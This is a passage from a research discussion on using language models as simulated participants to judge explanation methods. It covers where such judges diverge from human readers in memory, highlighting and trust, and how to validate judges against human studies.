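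Simulated participants are useful for finding faults in an experiment before anyone pays people to take part. A judge that sees only the explanation can check for leakage. If a random sentence works as well as the one an explanation method chose, the method has not helped the judge. Researchers can also try many wordings on simulated participants and use only a few in a human study.

But screening with simulated participants may rule out the wrong things. In the January experiment, the stronger judge was right on about 82% of the questions with added context before it saw a step-by-step explanation, and the explanation improved that by only 1 point. People improved most on those same questions, by 6 points, although that difference could be due to chance. A researcher relying on the judge might have dropped the questions as too easy. It is therefore sensible for tests with people to include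 a few explanations and question types that the judges rated poorly.

This kind of screening can't show how people will misread an explanation. The language models used as judges receive a word or sentence as text, so a longer coloured box can't make a word seem more important to them, as it does to people. Giving a model a picture of the highlights would bring the task closer to the human one, but researchers would still have to check that the model made the same mistakes as people.

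Language models in these tests also don't have to remember the explanation, because it is in the same prompt as the changed question, whereas Hase and Bansal's students had to remember explanations of earlier reviews. CoAX represents forgetting directly, but only with settings that came from human data.

A judge's predictions also don't show how much people will trust an explanation, and CoAX leaves out trust too. The volunteers in the January experiment became much more confident without becoming much more accurate, which in real use could lead them to accept wrong answers.

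Researchers who only want to know how a model will respond to an edited text can run the model on it, as Karvonen and colleagues point out. A simulated participant is worth using when researchers want to know what a reader can learn from an explanation, and sometimes that reader is a language model. Developers now use models to monitor other models' reasoning for safety problems, and the best test for that purpose uses the same monitor.

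For explanations meant for people, researchers should give people some of the same questions as the language model judge, under the same rules about guessing, and report how often their answers match with and without explanations. They should also check whether people and the judge rank the explanations in the same order, since a judge could answer many questions differently from people and still pick the explanation that helps them most. A good match would support using the judge for similar explanations and readers, but researchers would have to check again after changing the display, the task or the judge.
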